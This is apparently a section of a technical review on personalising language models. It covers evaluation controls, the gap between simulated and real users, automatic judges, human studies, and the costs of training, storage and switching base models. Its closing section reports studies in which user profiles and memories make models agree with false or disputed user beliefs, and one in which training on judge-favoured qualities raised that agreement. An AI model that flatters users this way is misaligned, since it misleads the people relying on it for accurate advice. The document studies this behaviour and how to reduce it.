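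Testing a method in a new task domain shows whether it has learned about people or only about one subject. For example, a model trained on flight choices might be tested on hotel choices. But if the same users appear in both domains, success doesn't show that the method works for new users.

Finally, a method that works with simulated users still needs testing with real ones. These tests don't form a strict order, because Kirk and colleagues' participants were real people but not new to the model, while CODuel's held-out students were new but simulated.

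| What was new | Study | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | PAHF | New requests from the same simulated users |
| Requests | Kirk and colleagues | Real people, using a model trained on their earlier ratings |
| Tasks | CAPE | New problems, but simulated people could recur |
| Users | PersonaMem-v2 | New simulated users from the same generator |
| Users | MRM | New real users; a gain of one or two points |
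| Users | Byrne and colleagues | 200 new users per task; training added nothing measurable |
| Users and topics | CODuel | New simulated students and new topics |
| Kinds of preference | RLPA | A drop of about 20 points |
| Kinds of preference | PPP | Improvement on eight preferences held back from training |
| Domains | Meta-LoRA | Wins fell from 79 to 73 per cent on new subjects |
| Domains, then real people | Bayesian teaching | From flights to hotels and shopping, then 500 people |
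| Real people | FSPO | Trained on simulated users, tested on 50 people |

### Five controls

Suppose generic answers fit users 50 per cent of the time, answers based on the population average fit 62 per cent of the time, and answers from a new method fit 66 per cent of the time. The method gains 16 points over generic answers, but only four of those points come from adapting to the individual. Each control below rules out a different explanation for a gain.

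| Control | How to run it for Tom | What a tie with the new method would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | Give the model no information about users | Personalisation isn't helping |
| Population average | Tell the model what most people want for this task | The gain comes from a better default |
| Another user's profile | Put Ines's profile in Tom's prompt | Any profile would have worked as well |
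| Unimproved prompt | Use the prompt as it was before training | Training added nothing |
| Mismatched training | Train with each user's history swapped for someone else's, then test with Tom's own | Training didn't learn how to use a person's history |

Giving Tom another user's profile during the test shows whether the system uses his information at all. A frozen model might pass this check because of its general abilities, even if the personalisation training taught it nothing. Swapping users' histories during training shows whether the system learned to use such information from that training.

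### MUSE, worked through

Byrne and colleagues ran four of these five controls on MUSE, a method for finding one prompt that helps a frozen model adapt to any user. In one task, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, predicted which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article. In the other, it predicted how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product.

MUSE works as follows:

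1. The researchers write a starting prompt that tells the model how to turn a user's history into a persona, containing a short summary, up to six examples and up to six rules.
2. The model writes personas for a few training users and uses them to predict choices held back from those users' histories.
3. The same model reads its mistakes and rewrites the prompt, with an instruction not to specialise in any one user.
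4. A program scores promising versions on the 30 validation users and keeps the best.
5. The researchers apply that version, unchanged, to 200 new users in each task.

The table shows the share of correct categories, where higher is better, and the average error in stars, where lower is better.

| Method | News categories | Product ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.5 per cent | 0.500 |
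| Persona built from another user's history | 66.5 per cent | 0.565 |
| Persona from an ordinary hand-written instruction | 74.5 per cent | 0.450 |
| MUSE, starting prompt | 77.5 per cent | 0.400 |
| MUSE, trained on mismatched histories | 74.0 per cent | 0.425 |
| MUSE, trained normally | 76.5 per cent | 0.425 |
| Five retrieved examples | 76.5 per cent | 0.285 |
| Twenty retrieved examples | 79.0 per cent | 0.250 |

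Personas clearly helped with news categories, and most of the benefit depended on having the right person's history. But training did not improve on the starting prompt, which did slightly better in both tasks, and it did not significantly beat training on mismatched histories. If the generic answer had been the only control, MUSE would have looked like a success, with a gain of 12 points.

Retrieved examples made little difference to news category predictions but greatly improved rating predictions. With 20 of the user's own past reviews in the prompt, the average error was 0.175 stars lower than with MUSE (p < 0.001). As with Ines's restaurant reviews, the examples show how strictly the user rates.

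The study has no control based on the population average. For ratings, a tester could add one by telling the model how often users in general give each number of stars.

### Why training may have failed, and how far the result reaches

Training can teach a model to use histories only if the training score is higher when the histories are right. Byrne and colleagues checked this on the 30 validation users. The trained prompt scored 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones in the news task, and 0.896 and 0.883 in the ratings task. If histories made no real difference, gaps at least this large would often appear by chance (p = 0.555 and 0.622). They conclude that the score contained no usable signal about individuals, so training could improve only the general wording of the prompt.

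That conclusion is stronger than the check can support. The check asked only two questions for each of 30 users, and on news the model answered 50 of the 60 correctly with the right histories and 48 with the wrong ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 5 points in favour of the wrong histories to 12 points in favour of the right ones. In the main test, with 200 users, a persona built from the wrong history did much worse than one built from the right one, so the score probably contains some information about individuals, but 30 users are too few to measure it reliably.

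Other results also suggest the validation score was a poor guide. Across nine versions of the news prompt, it averaged about nine points higher than the test score. The version with the best validation score, 87.2 per cent, scored only 75.5 per cent in the test. Training on 10, 20 and 40 users gave test scores of 74.0, 77.5 and 75.5 per cent, with no clear trend.

The main comparison also does not rule out a modest benefit, since the 95 per cent interval for the trained news prompt runs from 6.5 points worse than the starting prompt to 4.5 points better. The experiment covers only one model, two prediction tasks and one way of rewriting prompts, so it does not show that methods that train a model's weights, such as FSPO, fail. Byrne and colleagues suggest that prompt training might work with a score that penalises personas built from the wrong user's history.

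### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. Across 165 customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent throughout.

The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and as many as 77.8 per cent with simulated users, who were more cooperative. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. Simulated users tended to supply all the details at once. When something went wrong, they calmly tried another approach, whereas people were more likely to complain. Testing a model with simulated users like these will make it look better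 at finding out what people want than it is.

Zhou and colleagues combined these differences, along with differences in task outcomes and ratings, into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. In a small trial, a prompt written to correct the known faults lowered one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were playing a role, so customers with real problems might differ even more from the simulators.

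Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. The simulated participants ranked the tested models in the same overall order as the real ones. But in individual judgements, they agreed with the people they were playing far less closely than those people agreed with themselves. The simulated participants also chose different topics and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. A correct overall ranking may be enough to test a general assistant, but testing personalisation requires accurate individual judgements.

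Some methods also assume that users are more consistent than people are. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which asks a user to choose between pairs of answers. UserAlign assumes each choice is free of error and discards every estimate of the user's taste that conflicts with it, so it needs only a few questions. A careless click could therefore rule out the right estimate. The researchers tested UserAlign with real users as well as simulated ones, which is particularly important for a method that assumes users make no errors.

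### Training with unrealistic users

Simulated users matter even more when a model learns from them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in RLPA and PPP. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

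The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, which was not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent.

A conventional test would not have shown this. The table shows the scores, out of 100, that automatic judges gave each assistant when it talked to different simulated users.

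| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Model fine-tuned on a separate set of real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-playing model acts as the user. A difference appears only with more realistic users, and grows as conversations get longer. A developer who can't yet afford a human study should therefore test with a different kind of simulator from the one used in training.

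Giving the role-playing simulator varied personas raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55 to 61 per cent on a benchmark built from real requests. The fine-tuned simulator still produced a better assistant, with a win rate of 68 per cent. A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75 per cent.

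Fine-tuning does not always make a simulator realistic. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on real messages, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. They attribute the low score to its difficulty following detailed instructions about the customer it was meant to play.

Suh and colleagues trained their assistants to be generally helpful, not to adapt to individuals, so their study doesn't show that RLPA or PPP fails with real people. Singh and colleagues also used simulated users to train a model with FSPO, and found that real people preferred its answers. But if a model's gains are measured with the same simulator used to train it, they are weak evidence of how it will do with other users.

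### Whether automatic judges can replace users

Most studies of personalisation use a language model to judge which answer fits a user better. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared such judges with people, using 550 conversations from 50 real users. Three annotators and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, first decided which facts about a user were relevant to a new request.

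The annotators marked about 20 per cent of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between models and annotators. Different models can therefore agree well with each other and still misjudge what people consider relevant.

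The models then wrote personalised answers using only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators judged 54.6 per cent of these answers to be no better than a generic one. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above neutral on average, and personalisation made some open models' answers worse. Every automatic judge rated personalisation more highly than the annotators did. Several open models used as judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", although this made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

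Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, while the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.325. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. Ines might value a short answer with figures, even if an annotator considers it no better than the generic one.

Automatic judges also miss answers that ignore relevant information. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), each of two human annotators recognised 94.4 per cent of these errors, while the best automatic judge recognised 63.9 per cent. In 26.6 per cent of such cases, the judges instead labelled the answer too personalised. The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. Kimi K2.5 caught 66.5 per cent of personalisation errors but had a false alarm rate of 24.6 per cent, while Qwen3-32B caught 32.0 per cent with a false alarm rate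 of 2.5 per cent.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested their system, MySQA, with both simulated and real users. MySQA infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. It did well in tests with simulated users and automatic judges. The team then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system.

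The researchers were satisfied with 73 per cent of what MySQA produced. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as assuming that what was true of a few of a person's papers was true of all their work. Balepur and colleagues then gave four models definitions and examples of each error and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. None of the models did significantly better than always giving the more common answer.

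### Studies with human participants

Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and found that only two included studies with real end users.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a small study of this kind. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 choices between answers. The system, PReF, used these choices to estimate their preferences. In 15 further comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57.4 to 76.6). The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 comparisons were independent, probably because choices by the same person tend to be alike. Recruiting more people usually improves precision more than asking each person more questions.

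| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Generic, prompted and pooled models | Clearly better than the first two, slightly better than the pooled model |
| Bayesian teaching | 500 | Untrained models and another training method | Clear lead over untrained models only in some model families |
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | Untrained model and one trained on varied answers | Won 68 and 72 per cent |
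| PPP | 33 | Untrained model and GPT-5 | Rated 3.75, against 3.45 and 3.79 |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | 28 | GPT-4o | Won 67 per cent |
| Balepur and colleagues | 21 | No other system | Satisfied with 73 per cent of output |

Kirk and colleagues' study is the largest, and it has the control most of the others lack. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Another received a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on choices from an earlier study, one on everyone's choices pooled and the other with the additional list of numbers for each person.

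Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic and prompted ones. But using information about the individual improved only marginally on pooled training, much as in CAPE's tests with simulated users.

More recent individual data, or more of it, might give a larger gain. The data used was two years old, so some preferences had probably changed, and the earlier study had collected only about 46 ratings per person.

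A study with people can also measure the general quality of replies instead of their fit to the individual. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalised reply to an ordinary one in 62 per cent of comparisons. But the system had tailored the replies to simulated people, whose preferences the participants didn't know. For example, participants liked replies that asked before taking action, which many users would appreciate. The study shows that the replies were generally better, but it doesn't test whether the system can tailor a reply to the person reading it.

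### Evidence from older models

Many of the comparisons that favour training, including those for RLPA and CAPE, use models from 2024 and 2025. Even MUSE, published in September 2026, uses a model from 2025.

The results above for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those for GPT-6-Astra on JARVIS-Bench, show that newer models still have trouble using information about people. But in both tests, the models received that information in advance. A fair comparison with a trained model would need to measure how well a current frontier model does with a new user when it can ask questions and take notes, and neither test measures this.

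## Counting the cost of each route

A fair comparison of the two routes must also include their costs. Some arise once, some with every request and some with every new user. Users bear part of the cost.

The worked examples assume round prices of 1 dollar per million tokens that a model reads, 5 dollars per million that it writes, 2.50 dollars an hour for a GPU (the type of processor that trains and runs language models), and 20 dollars an hour for a person's time. Real prices vary widely between models, so developers should use their own.

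### Training costs

Zhao and colleagues trained RLPA on eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, according to the main text of their paper, although its appendix lists four. The model was trained through conversations with simulated users, based on 3,821 profiles. With four attempts per profile and up to ten exchanges per attempt, training could involve up to about 153,000 exchanges. Each exchange can take three calls to other models: one to play the user, one to judge the response and one to count how many slots of the inferred profile are right. Training could therefore require up to about 460,000 calls.

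Suppose the run takes a week and each call uses 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them input. The GPUs would cost 3,360 dollars and the calls about 460, for a total of roughly 3,800 dollars. Failed runs and engineers' salaries would add to this total, and could easily cost more than the successful run.

A cheap judge saves money but can make the reward less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues had models count the matching slots in pairs of profiles, GPT-4o-mini was exactly right 35 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 75 per cent. The response judge used in training was more reliable, agreeing with human raters in 87 per cent of cases.

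Jiang and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs, a newer type, to train their history-reading model on PersonaMem-v2. Training ran for about 500 steps, with 32 requests per step and eight attempts per request, for a total of about 128,000 attempts. GPT-5-Chat judged the open-ended fifth of these attempts three times each, which adds about 77,000 calls. The version with a compact memory takes more compute to train because each attempt includes eight memory updates as well as the final response, so the same number of attempts produces over a million pieces of text.

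The data cost money too. Only about 30 per cent of the questions that GPT-5 generated for PersonaMem-v2 passed the quality checks, so Jiang and colleagues would have needed to generate about 83,000 to get the 25,000 they kept. Many of the generated questions went through several rounds of checking.

CAPE needs far less computing. Its belief model has about 12,000 parameters, which an ordinary computer can fit quickly, but the complete preference profiles used to train it can be expensive. With 80 training problems and 50 users per problem, Bose and colleagues had up to 4,000 profiles for each subject area. If real people supplied them, answering 15 questions per profile at ten seconds each, this would take 167 hours and cost about 3,300 dollars per area. Fewer profiles might be enough.

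Reinforcement learning needs these resources too. The GRPO model that Bose and colleagues compared with CAPE learned from the same simulated population, and its training also took four GPUs and 20 passes through the data. They point out that collecting one complete profile takes about as many questions as a few training conversations. A profile of 15 criteria takes as many questions as three five-question conversations, and every answer gives the belief model specific information.

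A frozen agent such as PAHF has no training cost, but its developer still has to test it. Gan and colleagues used hosted models for a total of about 200 hours in their experiments with simulated users.

### Extra work for each request

Methods that add text to the prompt or generate extra answers cost more every time someone uses them.

| What the system adds | Extra tokens | Illustrative cost per request |
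|---|---|---|
| A compact memory | 2,000 read | 0.2 cents |
| A full history | 32,000 read | 3.2 cents |
| 30 candidate answers of 400 tokens instead of one | 11,600 written | 5.8 cents |
| A per-user adapter | None | Little, apart from loading the adapter |

Generating the candidates costs more than processing the user's history because generating text costs more than processing it. A developer can generate the candidates in parallel to reduce the delay, but must still pay to generate all 30 and to score them.

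PAHF usually makes two model calls for a routine request, one to pick out what matters in the retrieved notes and one to choose an action. Storing an answer or correction takes two or three more calls. RLPA's model writes its estimate of the user's profile before each response, which delays the response even if the user never sees the estimate.

Some methods that work inside the model also cause delays. *FleetPilot* (2026) stores each user's steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that shift the model's internal activations. It spends most of its extra running time finding the relevant vectors. *SPRInG* (2026) combines a per-user adapter with retrieved text by running two decoding paths and blending them. It skips the second path when a relevance check finds that the retrieved text is unlikely to help, which saves much of the extra computation.

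Jiang and colleagues' compact memory cuts the text the model reads for each response to a sixteenth. Building it from a history of 32,000 tokens takes eight updates, which together read about 46,000 tokens, including earlier versions of the memory, and write up to 16,000. At the assumed prices, that costs about 13 cents. Each later request saves 3 cents, so building the memory saves money only if the user makes at least five more requests.

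*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) recommends, for a similar reason, generating written profiles only for the group of users whose recommendations they improve. A streaming service can represent a user with little computation by averaging the embeddings of items in their history, whereas a written profile takes at least one model call per user and more whenever the service refreshes it. In the paper's sample, the group that benefited made up about 18 per cent of users.

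### When training pays for itself

If training costs F and then saves s on every request, it breaks even after F/s requests. Suppose a developer spends 5,000 dollars training a model to keep a 2,000-token memory, which replaces a 20,000-token history. The prompt becomes 18,000 tokens shorter, which saves 1.8 cents per request:

5,000 / 0.018 ≈ 278,000 requests

With 10,000 users, that is about 28 requests each.

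Prompt caching can greatly change this result. When two prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store the model's internal calculations for that text, reuse them, and charge less for the repeated part. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, sending the full history becomes much cheaper and training saves less money.

| Change to the example | Saving per request | Requests to break even |
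|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 cents | 278,000 |
| Half of requests use the cache | 0.99 cents | 505,000 |
| All requests use the cache | 0.18 cents | 2.8 million |
| An untrained model's summary already removes 16,000 of the tokens | 0.2 cents | 2.5 million |
| Salaries raise the training cost to 100,000 dollars | 1.8 cents | 5.6 million |

Caching helps most when a user sends many requests close together, because caches usually expire. If Tom asks one question a month, the provider will probably have to process his history again each time. If Ines asks 20 questions in an afternoon, nearly all of them can use the cache. Frequent users make most of the requests, so caching removes much of the saving that would have paid for the training. The provider can cache a history that comes first in the prompt and stays the same, but a retrieval system that selects different passages for each request keeps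 changing the text.

The fourth row of the table matters most for choosing between the two routes. An ordinary model can summarise a user's history, so a developer can shorten the prompt without training anything. The main reason to train a memory is therefore quality. In Liu and colleagues' test, untrained summaries lost most of the relevant preferences, whereas the trained memory slightly outperformed the full history. The break-even formula leaves out the value of better answers, which could justify training even if training never reduced the bill.

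### Storage for a million users

A rank-8 adapter stores 8 × (rows + columns) numbers for each matrix it modifies. Take a model with eight billion weights and 32 layers, and suppose the adapter changes only the query and value matrices, which help the model relate words to one another. In a typical design, the query matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix 4,096 by 1,024. The adapter then contains

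32 × 8 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (4,096 + 1,024)] ≈ 3.4 million numbers

At two bytes per number, this takes about 7 megabytes, so a million users need about 7 terabytes.

Published figures for storage per user are of the same order of magnitude. *SPRInG* reports about 6.2 megabytes for a rank-8 adapter, plus 0.3 megabytes of stored text. *FleetPilot* gives about 18 megabytes for the adapters in its comparison, and *User as Engram* (2026) estimates 14.2 terabytes for a million users, or 14.2 megabytes each. The differences depend on the model, the adapter's rank, the number of matrices it changes and the numerical precision used.

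Several methods store much less. *User as Engram* records facts about a person as small local changes to a model's parameters. TAP-PER, from *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), keeps about 32,000 numbers per user. *CARD* (2026) groups similar users and describes each individual with 128 numbers, few enough to keep on the user's device.

| Stored for each user | Size per user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
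| 128 preference numbers | 256 bytes | 0.26 gigabytes |
| A text memory of 2,000 tokens | About 8 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes |
| TAP-PER's 32,000 numbers | 64 kilobytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Local changes from *User as Engram* | 88 kilobytes | About 100 gigabytes |
| *FleetPilot*'s steering vectors | Under 1 megabyte | Under 1 terabyte |
| The rank-8 adapter in the example | 7 megabytes | 7 terabytes |

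The smaller methods also need parameters that all users share. TAP-PER has about 205 million of these, while OPPU trains a separate adapter of 4.2 million parameters for each user. TAP-PER therefore needs less total storage than OPPU only once there are about 50 users.

The cost of training adapters is a much stronger argument against them than the cost of storing them. If a terabyte costs 25 dollars a month, a million adapters cost 175 dollars a month to store. At one minute of GPU time each, training them takes almost 17,000 hours and costs about 42,000 dollars, and the developer has to pay again whenever users' preferences change enough to require retraining. TAP-PER roughly halves the training time per user compared with OPPU. *FleetPilot* can update a user's vectors without this training.

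Claims that a method avoids per-user costs need checking. *MTA* (2025) starts from a fixed bank of adapters trained on representative users, and describes this as removing the growth in storage and training costs as users are added. But it then merges adapters from the bank for each user and trains another small one on top. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) counts everything that a system has to keep, using the formula

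storage in bytes = 2 × (shared parameters + number of users × parameters per user)

For 1,024 users, MTA needs 22.47 gigabytes, while LINEUP, the paper's own method, needs about 0.15 gigabytes because users share most of its parameters.

### The user's time

CAPE asks five questions. If each takes ten seconds to answer, the user spends 50 seconds, worth about 28 cents at the assumed rate. That is roughly 15 times the 1.8 cents saved by shortening the prompt in the break-even example. A developer who looks only at the computing bill will therefore tend to ask too many questions.

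Those five questions raised CAPE's average score by about five points over the population average, or about one point per question. That gain may justify five questions for medical advice but not for a recipe. CAPE also doesn't carry answers over from one task or session to the next. PAHF asks at most one question per task and stores the answer, so each answer can help with many later tasks.

Liang and colleagues measured this burden as feedback frequency, the share of tasks in which the user answers a question or corrects a mistake. A low figure can mean that the agent has learned what the user wants, or that it has stopped asking too soon, as happened with the questions-only agent after preferences changed. Developers should therefore report errors alongside feedback frequency.

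Errors can burden the user heavily even when the system asks nothing. Over 500 requests, Gan and colleagues' agent with a full record of past choices in its prompt picked the wrong service about 270 times. The program that counted past successes made about 126 mistakes without asking the user any extra questions, and it too needed only two short model calls per request.

The timing of errors also matters, because a new user may leave after one or two bad answers. The table shows what percentage of responses suited the user in Zhao and colleagues' test with the familiar profile format.

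| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Unsuitable responses in ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, self-critique prompting | 13.5 | 40.5 | 85.1 | 91.9 | 2.5 |
| RLPA | 62.2 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 2.7 |

Over ten turns, the two systems gave almost the same number of unsuitable responses. In a conversation of only two turns, GPT-4o would average about 1.5 unsuitable responses and RLPA about 0.7. But RLPA's early lead can't come entirely from learning about the user, since every conversation began with "Hello". RLPA had also learned to write the short, casual replies that the judge favoured in every conversation. A developer might get some of the same benefit by prompting GPT-4o to write in that style.

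### Replacing the base model

Developers regularly move to newer models, and what they can keep depends on where they store information about users. A text profile can move to any model unchanged, and so can Gan and colleagues' table of past choices. In their experiments, the methods ranked in the same order with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B. CAPE's belief model is separate from the model that writes the answers, so a developer can replace one and keep the other.

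A hand-written procedure can also benefit from a better model without extra training. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, PAHF's household results improved while those of an agent without memory barely changed, so the gain came from better use of notes and feedback. On the shopping tasks, however, PAHF did slightly worse with the newer model. The developer therefore still has to test how a new model uses the notes, even if the notes transfer perfectly.

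Each adapter fits the matrices of one particular model, so a developer who changes the model has to retrain every user's adapter, and must have kept the users' histories to do so. Steering vectors depend on a model's internal activations, so they generally need rebuilding too, although this takes less computing.

The skill RLPA trains is stored in the model's weights, so a new base model needs another training run. The developer can reuse the profiles, simulated users and scoring program, which makes the second run cheaper to prepare, but has to pay for the computing again. If the developer changes models every six months, the 5,000 dollars in the break-even example has to be recovered within six months, which takes about 1,500 requests a day.

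Keeping the trained part separate could avoid this. For instance, a small model could write the memory and pass it to whichever hosted model answers the user. Jiang and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs, so a developer would need to check that a model can use memories written by another model equally well.

| Method | Costs that grow with users | Costs that grow with requests | When the base model changes |
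|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile or compact memory | Writing and updating a few kilobytes of text | Reading the text | Keep the text and test again |
| Frozen agent with notes, such as PAHF | Storing notes; early questions and mistakes | Extra model calls; some questions and corrections | Keep the notes and procedure, and test again |
| Best-of-N with personal reward models | Collecting data, training and storage | Writing and scoring every candidate | Keep the reward models if they accurately score the new model's answers |
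| Per-user adapters | Training and several megabytes of storage | Loading the adapter | Train every adapter again |
| Separate belief model, such as CAPE | Very little storage | Questions for each new task | Keep the belief model and test again |
| Trained policy, such as RLPA | Very little, unless the system stores profiles | Writing the profile; early mistakes | Train the shared model again |

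## Sycophancy, manipulation and privacy in personalised models

The information that helps an assistant explain a mortgage to Tom can also lead it to agree with him when he is wrong, or to mention his private life when doing so is inappropriate. Someone also has to store that information, and Tom may want it deleted.

### When a profile makes the model agree

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user when the facts or the situation warrant correction. Suppose Tom's profile records his belief that paying off debt always beats saving, and he asks whether to pay off early a mortgage that charges less interest than his savings earn. A sycophantic assistant would tell him to pay it off.

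In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile written from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

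| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 per cent | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 per cent | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 per cent | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 per cent | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 per cent | Not significant | Not significant |

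For three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of the difference. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after reading unrelated conversations with no information about the student, so personalisation can't account for all of its increase.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether it matters that the profile belongs to the user. They generated 3,298 messages from simulated users, each containing a claim labelled in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged.

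| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, no profile | −1.5 points |

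The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were reacting to what the profile said about this user. The users were synthetic, and their profiles were richer and tidier than many real memories, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often assistants mislead people.

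Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher rates in *PersistBench* because they searched for cases that cause failures. Each of their 200 sycophancy cases pairs a list of memories with a neutral question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs. The median model failed 97.8 per cent of them, meaning that at least one of its three answers was sycophantic. Failures fell substantially without the memories, so the memories caused much of the problem.

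A user's history can make a model give wrong answers to factual questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect on learners. A small model played a student who couldn't answer a question, discussed it with a larger model acting as teacher, and then tried again. When the teacher had access to a user's history, the students' accuracy was 10.5 per cent lower on average. The teachers were open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and stronger models may be less affected.

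These experiments all concern text in the prompt, but training can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write instructions for a judge that would reward qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions equated the quality with agreement, and those for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used GRPO to train a version of a small model on each of 20 such qualities, and compared it with a version trained on the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the versions trained on the qualities and 36.9 per cent in those trained on the opposites, and the gap had grown throughout training.

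The researchers chose the 20 qualities because these seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random qualities produced changes in both directions. Still, RLPA and many similar methods use a language model to judge how well an answer fits the user. Developers of these methods should check that the judge's instructions don't treat agreement with the user as a good fit.

### Keeping the profile without the agreement

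A system can leave memories out of requests where they aren't relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 60 per cent, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But the models' failures to use helpful memories properly rose from 20 to 97 per cent of the cases that needed them. Having a separate model select the memories preserved most of their usefulness but barely reduced sycophancy. Tom's opinion about debt is relevant to a question about his mortgage, so a relevance filter will include it.

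The better approach is to tell the model what kind of evidence a memory provides. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically improved a prompt by trial and error. The resulting prompt included instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. It balanced safety and usefulness better than a prompt that discouraged nearly all use of memory.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues intervene inside the model instead. Let h be the activations at one layer when the user's history is in the prompt, and v the change in them that the history caused. A small classifier reads h and estimates p, the probability that the history is distorting a fact. The system then replaces h with

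h − v, if p is at least τ

h + γ(p − 0.5)s, if p is below τ

where τ is a threshold, s is a direction that leads from personalised answers towards factual ones, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the first case the layer behaves as if the model had no history. In the second, the system makes a small adjustment towards the facts or towards the user's history.

The method raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.4 per cent in a model with eight billion weights that used retrieved history. Accuracy on questions about the user hardly changed, falling from 35.6 to 34.8 per cent. The method requires access to the model's activations. A developer using a hosted model could instead ask a factual question with and without the profile and compare the answers.

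### Details that don't belong in the answer

An accurate answer can still contain too much about the user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the examples of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery and an explanation of how language models work that opens with an unrelated food preference.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) usefully proposes that an assistant should use a personal detail only if the user would think of it in that situation. Someone who likes Sichuan food wouldn't think of that preference when checking the weather, so the assistant should ignore it. They might think of it when ordering dinner, so the preference can support the answer. A vegetarian would always consider their diet when ordering, so it should determine what the assistant suggests.

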